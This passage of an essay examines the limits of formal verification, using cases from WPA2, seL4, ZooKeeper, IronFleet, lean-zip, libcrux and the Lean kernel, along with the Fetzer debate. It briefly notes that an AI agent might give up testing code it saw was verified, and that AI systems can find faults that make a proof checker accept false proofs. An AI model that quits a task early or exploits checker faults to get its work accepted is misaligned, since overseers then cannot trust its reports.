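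Tools of this kind traditionally assume perfect cryptography, which means that an attacker can decrypt a message only with its key. Under that assumption, reusing a nonce is harmless, so the model would have had the same gap as before. Cremers and colleagues therefore added this rule:

```
if the attacker has   encrypt(m1, key, n)  and  encrypt(m2, key, n),  with m1 ≠ m2
then the attacker learns   key
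```

The rule gives the attacker the whole key, although a real attacker usually learns less. Overstating the attacker's power is safe because a proof against a stronger attacker also covers weaker ones, though the analysis may find attacks that wouldn't work in practice. The 2005 model had the opposite fault, because it left out behavior that real devices allow. Cremers and colleagues made other generous choices too, such as letting devices in their model send unencrypted messages even after installing a key.

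The main secrecy property looks much like the one from 2005:

```
the laptop has installed a session key  ∧  nobody has revealed the shared secret
    →  the attacker never learns that session key
```

A proof of secrecy now guarantees more, because in this model any reuse of a nonce reveals the key. The proof therefore has to rule out nonce reuse, which turned out to be the hardest part.

Without countermeasures, the model produces the reinstallation attacks. This is good evidence that it includes the behaviour that mattered, in the same way that a specification earns some trust by rejecting a program known to be wrong. Cremers and colleagues then added two countermeasures that Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested:

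- A device must not reset the nonce of a key that it has already installed and is still using.
- A device must delete its group key before it goes to sleep.

With both in place, they proved that the session and group keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides. The proof has about 70 intermediate and final results, and Tamarin needed human guidance for only three of them. The rest took about two hours on an eight-core computer. They found no further attacks.

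The new model has limits too. Reinstalling a group key on the laptop may let an attacker replay old broadcasts, and Cremers and colleagues neither proved this impossible after the repairs nor found a way to do it. They also assume, based on their reading of the standard, that a single session never runs the two handshakes at the same time. The model doesn't cover faults in particular products, such as Kr00k, a flaw in which some Wi-Fi chips kept encrypting and transmitting messages after a device had disconnected.

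Researchers can correct a model that leaves out something important, and then prove what the earlier proof only seemed to establish. But Cremers and colleagues already knew about the attacks when they decided what to include in their model. A team with the same model in 2005 would have found the problem, but it would have needed a reason to add packet counters and the power-saving mode to a proof about a handshake.

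### Processor timing and the seL4 kernel

The seL4 kernel's developers knew about the gap in their model from the start. They proved that the C code matches its specification, and they also proved a confidentiality property. Under this property, if programs A and B run on the same computer and must not communicate, two runs that differ only in A's secrets must look the same to B. The proof covers storage channels, which are ways for B to learn something from data that the kernel manages.

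The model leaves out timing. A real processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which programs that take turns on the processor often share. Suppose A reads a large block of memory if a secret bit is 1 and reads nothing if it is 0. A's reads push B's data out of the cache. When B next runs, it times its own reads, and slow reads indicate that the bit was 1. The model includes the contents of memory but not access times, so B's observations are the same for either value of the bit, and the theorem holds.

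The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model captures every relevant channel, but according to seL4's own documentation, "We know this not to be the case." The theorem is still valid, but its conclusion applies only to the channels in the model. That is enough for many users. If all the programs on a medical device come from one trusted supplier, there is little risk in their timing one another, whereas a cloud company that rents one processor to competing customers needs confidentiality that also covers timing.

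The system had to change before the gap could be closed, because no one can prove that a kernel prevents timing interference if it does nothing to prevent it. In *Time Protection*, Ge (2018) designed mechanisms that stop one group of programs from affecting another's timing, built them into an experimental version of seL4, and measured their effectiveness and overhead on two kinds of processor. The design gives each group its own copy of the kernel, and the kernel carries out its protective operations whenever the processor switches between copies.

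*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) then proposed a proof for hardware that meets a stated contract. The proof would turn what the old model left out into an explicit domain assumption about the processor. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) builds on the existing confidentiality proofs, in which each group of programs already gets a fixed slice of time in a fixed order, so the amount of work A does cannot affect when B's turn starts.

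The proof has to reach the C code to be as strong as the older proofs, and that work has been slow. In *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, Liang (2025) works on extending the link between the C code and an intermediate version of the kernel written in Haskell, another programming language, to show that the C code touches only memory addresses inside the right partition. This approach doesn't need a clock, because programs that never use the same part of the cache can't push each other's data out of it. The seL4 Foundation states that people must deal with timing channels in the verified kernel empirically, which in practice means measuring them.

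### Steps that are not single steps in ZooKeeper

A model can also include the right events but make them too simple. ZooKeeper is a program that keeps identical copies of important data on several servers, so that other software can still use the data when a server crashes. One server is the leader and the rest are followers. In *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2025), Ouyang, Huang and colleagues describe modelling ZooKeeper in TLA+, a language for specifying systems as sequences of steps, and checking the models with a model checker called TLC.

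When a new leader takes over, it sends each follower a message called NEWLEADER. In the protocol's published description, the follower responds by doing two things in one indivisible step: it updates its epoch, a number that identifies the leader's term of office, and it accepts the leader's history of transactions. It then sends an acknowledgement. The Java code does this instead:

1. It updates the epoch.
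2. It hands any uncommitted transactions to another thread, which writes them to a log.
3. It sends the acknowledgement.

A server can crash between any two of these steps. If the follower stops after the first, it could restart with the new epoch but without the transactions that belong to it. The second step also relies on the other thread, which works at its own pace, so the follower may send the acknowledgement before the log entry exists. The leader could then count a copy that the follower later loses in a crash. The official TLA+ model includes neither state because it treats all three steps as one. TLC can therefore show that the modelled servers never disagree, but this result does not cover the Java code, for which users need the same guarantee.

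TLA+ makes it easy to overlook concurrency within a single server, since every action in the language is indivisible and it is natural to put related operations into one action. Ouyang and colleagues inspected TLA+ models of five other systems, including MongoDB and etcd, and found that they often left out this concurrency.

Engineers also have a good reason to keep the steps large. If three servers each perform one step, the steps can happen in 3! = 6 orders. If each server performs three smaller steps in a fixed sequence, the number of orders is:

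```
9! / (3! × 3! × 3!) = 1,680
```

Crashes and lost connections multiply this further. Even with the large steps, ten days was not enough for TLC to finish checking the official model with three servers, three transactions, and up to three crashes and three network failures.

Ouyang and colleagues had written the official models themselves, and they found the gaps by comparing the models with the source code. To close them, they write each part of the model at several levels of detail. To check the response to NEWLEADER, they split it into three actions and use simpler versions of the other parts. A simpler version must keep every action that can affect the detailed part. They also separately compare the model's behaviour with that of the real code, since a detailed model can still contain mistakes.

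The researchers used these models to find six serious bugs that broke five of ZooKeeper's correctness properties. They then used the same models to check the fixes, which ZooKeeper's developers have since adopted, and revised the protocol to make it easier to implement correctly.

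## Where are the bugs in verified software?

The ZooKeeper models were separate from the Java code, so the code could do things that the models left out. Developers can narrow this gap by proving theorems about the code that runs, as seL4's developers did. Researchers have since searched several such systems for bugs and found some in every system described here, mostly in parts that the proofs did not cover.

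### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of a service on several servers, so that it survives when one of them crashes. Chapar stores data on several servers and lets clients read it from any of them. The researchers read the code, compared the systems with one another, and ran tests that duplicated network packets and interrupted disk writes. They found 16 bugs:

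| Part of the system | Bugs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | nine made servers crash or hang |
| Verification tools | 3 | two made unverified programs look verified; one kept the prover from starting |
| Specifications | 2 | wrong programs could pass |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The shim layer is the unproved code that connects a verified program to the operating system, for example by sending messages over the network. One of its bugs broke Chapar's main promise, that a client who can see an effect can also see its cause:

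1. Client A stores "NA" under a key, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key.
3. The network delivers a second copy of A's first update to the server that client C uses, and the server applies it again.
4. Client C reads "Reply", but finds "NA" where the request should be.

The algorithm assumes a reliable network, but Chapar's servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose, repeat or reorder packets. The developers replied that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as they modeled it. That is true, but they had also written the code that used UDP, so they were responsible for fixing the false domain assumption.

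The specification bug in IronFleet concerned repeated requests. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, so the server may receive it twice. If the request is "add 1 to the counter", carrying it out twice gives the wrong total. IronFleet's code recognized duplicates and ignored them, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues turned this behavior off by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. This is a mutation check of the kind described earlier. With an adequate specification, the verifier would have rejected the changed program.

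IronFleet's developers did not regard this as a bug. They had known about the omission, and they pointed out that an application could remove duplicates itself. The code did more than its specification required, so users of the existing server would not have noticed the omission. But a programmer who later broke the feature by accident would have received no warning.

The other specification bug was a vacuous check in one of Chapar's example clients. Inside a branch that ran only if a post contained the word "Uploaded", the program checked that the post was not empty. It should have checked the photo.

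The most alarming of the three tool bugs was in NuBuild, the program that built IronFleet. NuBuild ran the verifier on each file and read its output. If the prover crashed, the output contained a summary with an error count of zero, followed by a message reporting the crash. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary, so it accepted any program, even one that asserted "false". The prover in the IronFleet download could not even start, because the download combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries. Anyone can test for this kind of fault by giving the verifier a program that should fail.

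### What the proofs seem to have prevented

Fonseca and colleagues searched for bugs in the protocols over more than eight months and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without such proofs, including ZooKeeper. All four had protocol bugs, 12 in total. Distributed protocols are hard to implement, so the difference is good evidence that the proofs helped.

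They explain it by redundancy, since a programmer's mistake in verified code survives only if the specification or the verifier also has a fault that happens to hide it. IronFleet's specification had a gap, but the server worked correctly because the code had no mistake there.

However, only 12 of the 555 bugs in the sample, about 2%, were protocol bugs. Storage and management tools accounted for 390, and the verified prototypes had few such features. Proving the protocol correct removes some of the hardest bugs to find, but a company that did this for its own database might still get almost as many complaints. The researchers warn against comparing the bug totals for proved and unproved systems, because the prototypes were small and had few users.

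One of the 11 shim-layer bugs is hard to classify. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server crashed while listing the missed requests. The function that makes the list calls itself once for each entry, and these calls used up the stack, a limited area of memory. Fonseca and colleagues blame the runtime, the supporting software that the function runs on, because the proofs did not cover memory use. But one could reasonably call it a bug in the verified code, because Verdi's tools generated the function from that code.

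An earlier study of compilers had a similar result. Fonseca and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source program requires. According to the 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), the tests found faults in CompCert's unproved front end but none in its verified optimization passes.

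### A hundred million runs of lean-zip

The main subject of that post is lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte:

```
decompress(compress(data)) = data
```

By itself, this theorem is a weak specification, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it, though lean-zip also has proofs about the compression format. The theorem also applies only to files that lean-zip compressed itself, but an attacker would send a file made some other way.

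The blogger looked for such attacks by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent running the tests would not see that the code was verified and give up. Sixteen fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they did find two faults.

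One was in Lean's runtime, which every program written in Lean relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime sets aside 24 + n bytes of memory, and it does the addition in 64-bit arithmetic. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes can claim that its contents take up 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, and then:

```
24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1)  =  2⁶⁴ + 23,  which wraps round to 23
```

The Lean 4 runtime sets aside 23 bytes and then lets the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. It uses the same kind of arithmetic as Hoare's toy machine, on which 3 + 1 can equal 0. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

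The other fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which had no theorems proved about it. The parser read the claimed size from the file and tried to allocate that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the archive. A file with a claimed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The check would also have stopped the 156-byte file from reaching the fault in the runtime.

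The clean result in the rest of the code is probably due to Lean's type system rather than the proofs. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, with or without theorems, and the agent credited the type system in its own assessment. The archive parser supports this explanation, because it had no proofs and still showed no memory errors of its own. The tools looked for crashes and invalid memory access, so they would not normally detect a file decompressed into the wrong text.

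The blogger says early in the post that the archive parser was never verified, but when he describes his set-up, he calls all the code he tested verified, including the archive handling. If someone who has studied a program this closely can call unverified code verified, its users are unlikely to know which parts were verified.

### Thirteen reports about libcrux

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a preprint, also examines this boundary in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Cryspen developed libcrux and described it as formally verified. The preprint lists thirteen vulnerabilities, two of which were already known. Nine of the thirteen were in unverified code and four were in specifications or proofs.

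A typical example of the nine comes from Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026), a post by Kobeissi's firm. (Cryspen spun off its cryptographic engineering as CE Labs in June 2026, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026), and Kobeissi's firm now uses the new name for earlier events too.) The library checks digital signatures under a standard called ML-DSA, and must reject any signature that contains too large a number. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, the figures are:

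```
limit in the standard             131,072 − 78       =  130,994
limit in libcrux                  2 × 131,072 − 78   =  262,066
largest number a signature can hold                     131,072
```

No signature could exceed libcrux's limit, so the check never rejected anything. A dishonest signer could produce signatures that libcrux accepted and other software rejected. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27359 · Crates.Io · Libcrux-Ml-Dsa* (2026) relays an advisory that confirms the fault, and the developers fixed it in March.

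Another of the nine resembles the attack on WPA2. As Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) explains, hpke-rs numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter. In released versions, the counter went back to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, and the library began reusing nonces. The library had a check for this, but it compared the counter with a number larger than any 32-bit counter can reach.

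### Cryspen's reply

Cryspen replied on 12 February 2026. Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that bugs had repeatedly turned up in wrappers and platform-specific code, while large verified components stayed free of them. He stressed that libcrux was pre-release and only partly verified, and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

His longest record is for HACL*, an older library he helped build, which Firefox and Linux use. Its 245,000 lines of verified source generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly, which rely on another 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, the project twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often reported bugs in the unverified C, although it makes up little more than 1% of the code that runs.

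The two specification errors deserve more attention than Bhargavan gives them. He does not describe either one, but he says that the team had to change the code as well as the proofs, which suggests that the code had implemented a wrong specification and passed verification. The count of errors comes from the project itself.

Bhargavan's reply could not have covered Kobeissi's four reports about libcrux's specifications and proofs, which all came after it. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* presented three of them the same day, and the firm added the fourth a week later. The signature fault above and a second fault in the same verifier were also reported after the reply. But Bhargavan also left out several earlier reports, including the one about the repeating counter in hpke-rs.

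### Wrong specifications and right code

The clearest of the four errors concerns ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand x, it multiplies by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A computer can round by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder:

```
standard               (3329 × x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ
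libcrux specification  (3329 × x + 1664) / 2ᵈ
```

The number 1,664 belongs in the compression formula, which divides by 3,329, and somebody apparently copied it from there. The results differ widely for small d:

| d | x | Standard | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,665 | 2,496 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The specification is plainly wrong, but Symbolic Software overstates the error when it claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for the values of d that ML-KEM uses. They agree in the last row, where the division gives 0 either way because 1,664 and 1,024 are both less than 2,048.

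The running code used the correct formula, but the definition it was to be checked against was wrong. The two give different answers, so a proof that they match would have failed, and somebody would have had to find out why. Symbolic Software's argument that complete proofs would only have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition therefore does not hold. The wrong definition lasted from August 2024 because the build accepted the relevant module without checking its proof.

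The other reports describe similar errors. The specification for ML-KEM encryption omitted a conversion between two representations of a polynomial, though the code performs it correctly. One lemma stated that every 12-bit number (0 to 4,095) fits in a single bit. The documentation listed that lemma's module as fully verified, but the build skipped the module's proofs by default because they were slow. Symbolic Software found no automated process that ran them.

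The fourth error is in a specification of multiplication for ML-DSA, which defined the product of x and y as x × x. By this definition, 3 times 0 is 9. The proofs also assumed rules about multiplication, such as that anything times zero is zero. The definition contradicts these rules, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. However, the developers had hidden the definition from the solver, so it used only the rules, which Symbolic Software says describe ordinary multiplication. The firm showed that the definition and the rules were inconsistent, but it did not produce a wrong program that had passed verification because of this.

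None of the four reports describes a wrong result from the running code, so Bhargavan's statement about the verified code holds if "bug" means wrong behaviour. But users were told in the documentation that the code had a proof, when nobody had checked that proof, and they could not tell that the code was right for some other reason. The error in HACL* was of a more dangerous kind, because the specification and the code were probably both wrong.

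Both firms have something to gain. Cryspen needs people to trust the verification tools and verified software it builds. Symbolic Software, a consultancy, sells security audits, and finding faults in a well-known library is good publicity. But little here depends on trusting either firm, because anyone can repeat the arithmetic in the tables, and the developers merged fixes for both faults in the signature verifier.

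Kobeissi (2026) later tested what the tools might let through, using five deliberately insecure examples in *Verification Facade*. All five compiled, passed their tests and went through the translation step before verification without a warning. They show that such gaps are possible, but not that anyone has shipped code with them.

### A proof checker that accepted 0 = 1

In all these cases, either the theorem was true for what it covered or nobody had checked the proof. A fault in Lean that became public in July 2026 was different, because Lean checked false proofs and accepted them. Users trust a theorem because Lean's kernel, which checks every proof, has accepted it.

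*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) recounts how, on 25 July, somebody published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Both the kernel and Nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it. Three days later another user traced the proof to a fault in the kernel, which did not check that an expression for reading part of a data structure referred to the right kind of structure. With further manipulation, a value of one type could pass as a value of another, which made it possible to prove anything. Brossard used the fault to prove that 0 = 1.

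Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, submitted a fix the day the fault was reported, and it reached the development version the next day. No stable release contained the fix when Brossard wrote on 2 August.

An engineer is unlikely to trigger this fault by accident. An attacker has to run specially written code inside Lean, perhaps through a package that the victim's project imports. The serious tool bugs in Fonseca and colleagues' study were outside the part that reasons about proofs, but this one was at the centre of that part, and a second checker did not catch it.

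De Moura expects more cases like it, because AI systems are very good at finding such faults. This slightly weakens Kleppmann's argument that a nonsensical proof from a language model does no harm, because the model may find a fault that makes the checker accept the proof.

### What a count of bugs can show

The number of known bugs depends partly on where people looked. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, and they acknowledge that they may have missed bugs in other parts of the trusted base. They also studied only three systems and 16 bugs, too few to give a reliable rate.

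The total also depends on what counts as a bug. IronFleet's developers would have counted 15, and the Verdi crash could be put in a different category. A count also gives equal weight to bugs of different severity. Kobeissi's thirteen include a counter that could expose encrypted messages and an unnecessary step that reduced the randomness of a key from 256 bits to 251, which is still far too many to guess.

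We cannot tell which part is riskier from a count of nine bugs in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs unless we also know the size of each part. The HACL* figures are more useful because they include relative size. If most of the reported bugs are in about 1% of the running code, that code has far more bugs per line than the rest, even though Bhargavan gives no exact number.

Bug counts made after release also miss every bug that the proof work removed. When Apple verified its cryptographic library, it found that an early version of its ML-DSA code was missing a step and could, in rare cases, produce wrong output. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that Apple fixed the bug before any device used the code, and that ordinary testing would probably not have found it.

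The counts are most useful for deciding where to look next. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor. On the evidence so far, a reviewer should leave the proofs to the proof checker and start with those specifications and descriptions, along with the code around the verified part. The 26,000 lines are still a lot to read, at about three times the length of seL4's C code.

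## Does a proof about the wrong model prove nothing?

Any of those 26,000 trusted lines could be wrong, and proving more theorems from them would not help. Some people conclude that the whole exercise is futile, because a proof about a description can never reach the machine itself. Their argument has four steps:

1. A proof of correctness concerns a model.
2. No proof connects the model to the world.
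3. Every model differs from the world somewhere.
4. Therefore, we learn nothing about the real system from the proof.

This argument draws on three papers, from 1979, 1985 and 1988. None of them makes it in exactly this form, and their authors disagreed with one another.

### The three papers

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) is mainly about how people come to believe proofs. A mathematician with a new proof explains it to colleagues, who look for mistakes, restate it in their own words and use the theorem in their own work. They come to trust the theorem if it holds up. Even then, problems can remain unresolved for years. In one of the paper's examples, an American and a Japanese team announced contradictory results in topology. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese team reconsidered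 its result after a third group reached the American one by a different method.

They argued that nobody will do this for a program, because verifications are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer still doesn't know the limits within which the program will work, or what happens beyond them.

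Part of De Millo and colleagues' argument is now out of date. They thought fully automatic verifiers were out of the question, and noted that nobody had yet verified a working system. Since then, people have verified seL4 and CompCert, and software checks proofs that no mathematician would read. But people still have to read the specifications and argue about them.

Brian Cantwell Smith started from a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station had picked up its own radar signals reflected by the rising moon. The people assessing the threat did not believe the report, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York.

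Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, saw no reason to think that a proof of the station's software would have prevented this. He drew three boxes in a row for the computer, the model and the world. A proof concerns the relationship on the left, between the computer and the model, because it compares a program with a specification written in terms of the same model. For the relationship on the right, between the model and the world, he wrote that "we have no theory". He wanted computer scientists to call the result of a proof "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

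The philosopher James Fetzer gave the argument its most provocative form in *Program Verification* (1988). He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause things to happen in a physical machine. Deduction can establish facts about an algorithm with certainty, but people can learn how a physical machine behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility".

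### Testing the steps

Hardly anyone disputes that a proof concerns a model, although there is a clever exception. In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) considers a specification logically equivalent to "true". Every program meets it, including one running on a real computer, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim that nobody can verify a physical program, but only with a specification that rules nothing out. Anything more useful, such as that a valve will shut, depends on how the machine behaves.

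No proof connects a model to the world. Barwise accepts this in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 article for mathematicians, and points out that it is true of all applied mathematics. In a letter to Barwise's column, the MIT mathematician Richard Dudley gave the example of predicting a satellite's orbit very accurately without claiming to prove that the satellite will be in a particular small region. We still learn something from the orbit calculation, so the lack of such a proof does not mean that we learn nothing.

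People judge a model by other kinds of evidence, such as how well its predictions have turned out. Barwise thinks models of computers do better than most by this standard, because engineers built the machines and know how they work. In their reply to Fetzer, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young went down to single logic gates. A physical gate doesn't always behave like the mathematical function it stands for, but they considered the gap small enough to ignore. Ignoring the gap is reasonable for a gate on a chip in normal conditions, but it would be much less reasonable for a model of a tired pilot's behaviour.

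The claim that every model differs from the world somewhere is also true because, as Smith explains, a model that left nothing out would be as unmanageable as the world. One of his examples is the computers that control traffic lights, which detect waiting vehicles by their metal. Models of traffic leave out the temperaments of taxi drivers, which don't affect whether a taxi is detected. They also tend to leave out bicycles, which contain too little iron to trigger the detector, so a cyclist may wait at a red light for a very long time.

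Both are omissions, but only the one about bicycles affects whether the light will change for everyone waiting. The sceptical argument therefore also needs the premise that the difference between the model and the world is relevant to the property proved. Smith himself comes close to stating this premise when he writes that all models fail to match the world in indefinitely many ways, and that the one at Thule failed "in a crucial and relevant way".

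With this premise added, the argument no longer applies to all proofs. A critic has to name a difference between the model and the system and show how it could make the property fail. The same difference can matter for one property of a system and not for another. For example, the model behind the WPA2 handshake proof left out key reinstallation, and this omission mattered for the privacy of the traffic but not for the secrecy of the session key.

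A sceptic could reply that nobody knows in advance which differences matter. The designers at Thule, for example, never thought of the moon. This is a good reason to be less confident, especially when the surroundings are poorly understood. Smith expects models to work better for warehouse inventories and flight paths than for negotiations. Barwise says that modelling a computer, or the solar system, is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling the person who uses it. Neither view supports treating all proofs as equally worthless.

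Even where a relevant difference exists, a proof can still help locate a fault. If the software at Thule had come with a proof, the investigators would have had good reason to check the specification and the radar before they searched the code.

### How much certainty did anyone promise?

Fetzer's article started a furious argument. In a letter headed *Editorial Process Verification*, ten researchers (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, because nobody in the field claimed that a proof absolutely guarantees what happens on real hardware.

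Fetzer replied that Hoare had claimed it. Fetzer could point to a sentence from 1969 in which Hoare calls programming an exact science because the consequences of running a program can in principle be worked out from its text. *Can Programs Be Verified* (University at Buffalo, 2012) reproduces the full sentence, which limits this to running the program "in any given environment". Dudley noticed that Barwise had left out those words when quoting the sentence.

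Barwise answered that an "environment" could be the actual computer or a mathematical description of one, and Hoare's claim holds only for the description. But Hoare's remark in the same paper about the reliability of the electronics suggests that he did not think proofs could remove every doubt about a physical machine.

The two sides were closer than their tone suggests. Fetzer denied having said verification was useless. He objected to pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. He accepted what he called relative verification, which can apply to physical systems but is never conclusive, and most of his opponents were defending much the same thing.

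One of the ten was Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety. She has since written, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent. Smith makes the same point. Leveson could have held this view in 1989 without agreeing with Fetzer, because consistency between two models is worth having if both are good.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks Fetzer's argument works only against people who claim verification makes testing unnecessary. A few people have come close to claiming this, as in the University of Maryland course notes. For anyone else, the argument is a reminder to be careful with the word "guarantee".

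Barwise distinguished program correctness from system correctness, a distinction the others mostly ignored. Program correctness means that a program carries out the intended algorithm, while system correctness means that the whole machine does the intended job in its surroundings, which also requires the algorithm to be the right one. He was optimistic about proving program correctness but much less so about system correctness, because proving that requires a model of the users and everything else around the computer.

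### The microprocessor that was "proved"

Both sides cited Avra Cohn, a Cambridge researcher. The ten letter-writers recommended her report on a microprocessor called VIPER, and Fetzer praised a forthcoming paper of hers about what "proof" means for hardware. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, part of Britain's Ministry of Defence, had designed VIPER in the 1980s for safety-critical uses. Its promoters advertised it as having a mathematical proof of correctness.

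The design consisted of several descriptions, each more detailed than the one before. The most abstract described what each instruction should do, and the most detailed described the logic gates. Cohn used a proof checker to show that the top two descriptions agreed, and completed part of the proof for the next level down, which described the chip's main components. The designers relied on simulation to check the link from that level to the gates.

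Charter Technologies, a company that had licensed VIPER, sued the ministry in 1991, alleging that it had misrepresented the proof. The company went into liquidation before a court could rule, so no judge had to decide what "proved" means. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie discussed the dispute in *Computers, Formal Proofs, and the Law Courts* (1992).

The word "proved" was an overstatement for two reasons. The chain of proofs was incomplete, which more work could have fixed. But even a complete chain would have ended at a description of the gates, not at the physical chip the customer was buying. Cohn made this point herself, and Paulson commends her for focusing on claims that exaggerated what people had verified.

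An honest claim for VIPER would have named the two descriptions compared in each proof. "We have proved that this description of the instructions agrees with this description of the internal steps" is accurate, and it gives a buyer reason to ask about the remaining levels, which "proved correct" does not.

### What a proof does to doubt

The reasonable alternative to the sceptical argument is to read every correctness theorem as a conditional. In the letters of the reference model, with W for the domain assumptions, M for the computer, P for the program and R for the requirement, the theorem is:

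```
if W and M are true, then a machine running P satisfies R
```

Conversely, if the system violates R, then something in W or M is false, or there is a mistake in the proof or its tools. After a proof, any remaining doubt is therefore about these assumptions rather than the code.

The list of assumptions is usually easier to check than the program. De Millo and colleagues stressed that changing one line can ruin a program unpredictably, so an engineer cannot judge a large program by inspecting its lines one at a time. Assumptions can often be checked separately, by people who know the subject. For the level crossing described earlier, a mechanic can time the gate and the railway can say how fast its trains go, and neither needs to understand the program.

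A long list can still add up to a lot of doubt. Suppose a proof rests on 20 assumptions, and each is false with a probability of at most 1%. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. So:

```
P(at least one is false)  ≤  20 × 0.01  =  0.20
P(all 20 are true)        ≥  1 − 0.20   =  0.80
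```

This holds whether or not the assumptions are independent. If each is false with a probability of exactly 1%, the way they are related determines where the true figure lies:

| Relation between the assumptions | Probability that all 20 are true |
|---|---|
| no two are ever false together | 80% |
| independent | 0.99²⁰, or about 82% |
| all are true or all are false | 99% |

Twenty assumptions that each look safe may therefore leave a one-in-five chance that the guarantee doesn't apply. To be 99% sure that it applies, without knowing how the assumptions are related, engineers would have to reduce each one's chance of being false to 0.05%. If some assumptions are more doubtful than others, engineers should start with the most doubtful. If one has a 10% chance of being false and the other nineteen have a 0.1% chance each, the chance that at least one is false is at most 11.9%, and most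 of that comes from the first.

The percentages are the weak part of the calculation. A mechanic who has timed a gate a thousand times can give a reasonable figure, but nobody can measure the chance that the designers have forgotten something like the moon. Ladkin remarks in another message in the same discussion that there is no good guide to making such estimates of confidence. A partial remedy is to add "nothing important is missing from this list" to the list, with an honest guess beside it. For a system in unfamiliar surroundings, that guess may be larger than all the other figures combined.

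### Being slightly wrong

A false assumption removes the guarantee, but the system may still work. The level-crossing proof assumes that the gate closes in 10 seconds and that trains stay below 72 km/h. A train at 75 km/h violates the second assumption and covers the 200 metres between the trigger point and the crossing in 9.6 seconds. If the gate actually closes in 9 seconds, it is still down before the train arrives.

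The 20% calculated above is therefore an upper limit on the chance of losing the guarantee, and the chance of failure may be much lower. If the system fails in one out of ten cases where some assumption is false, the overall chance of failure is at most 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%.

Even a small error can also make the theorem inapplicable. Suppose the gate does take exactly 10 seconds, but a train travels at 72.1 km/h. The train reaches the crossing about a hundredth of a second before the gate is down, so the requirement fails. A hundredth of a second wouldn't hurt anyone, but the theorem no longer applies and gives no information about how bad the failure will be.

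The cure is to prove the property with a margin. If the gate starts to come down when the train is 250 metres away, the proof works for any speed below 90 km/h:

```
250 metres / 10 seconds  =  25 metres per second  =  90 km/h
```

The railway still expects trains to stay below 72 km/h, but an error of up to 18 km/h no longer matters. Road users wait longer, however, because the gate now starts to close 2.5 seconds earlier for a train at 72 km/h, and the difference is greater for a slow goods train.

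Barwise has this kind of case in mind when he says that conclusions will be close to the facts if the axioms are, provided the world is "continuous enough". Speeds and distances usually are continuous enough, but programs often are not. De Millo and colleagues describe programs as "jagged and full of holes and caverns". For example, a laptop either reuses a packet number or doesn't.

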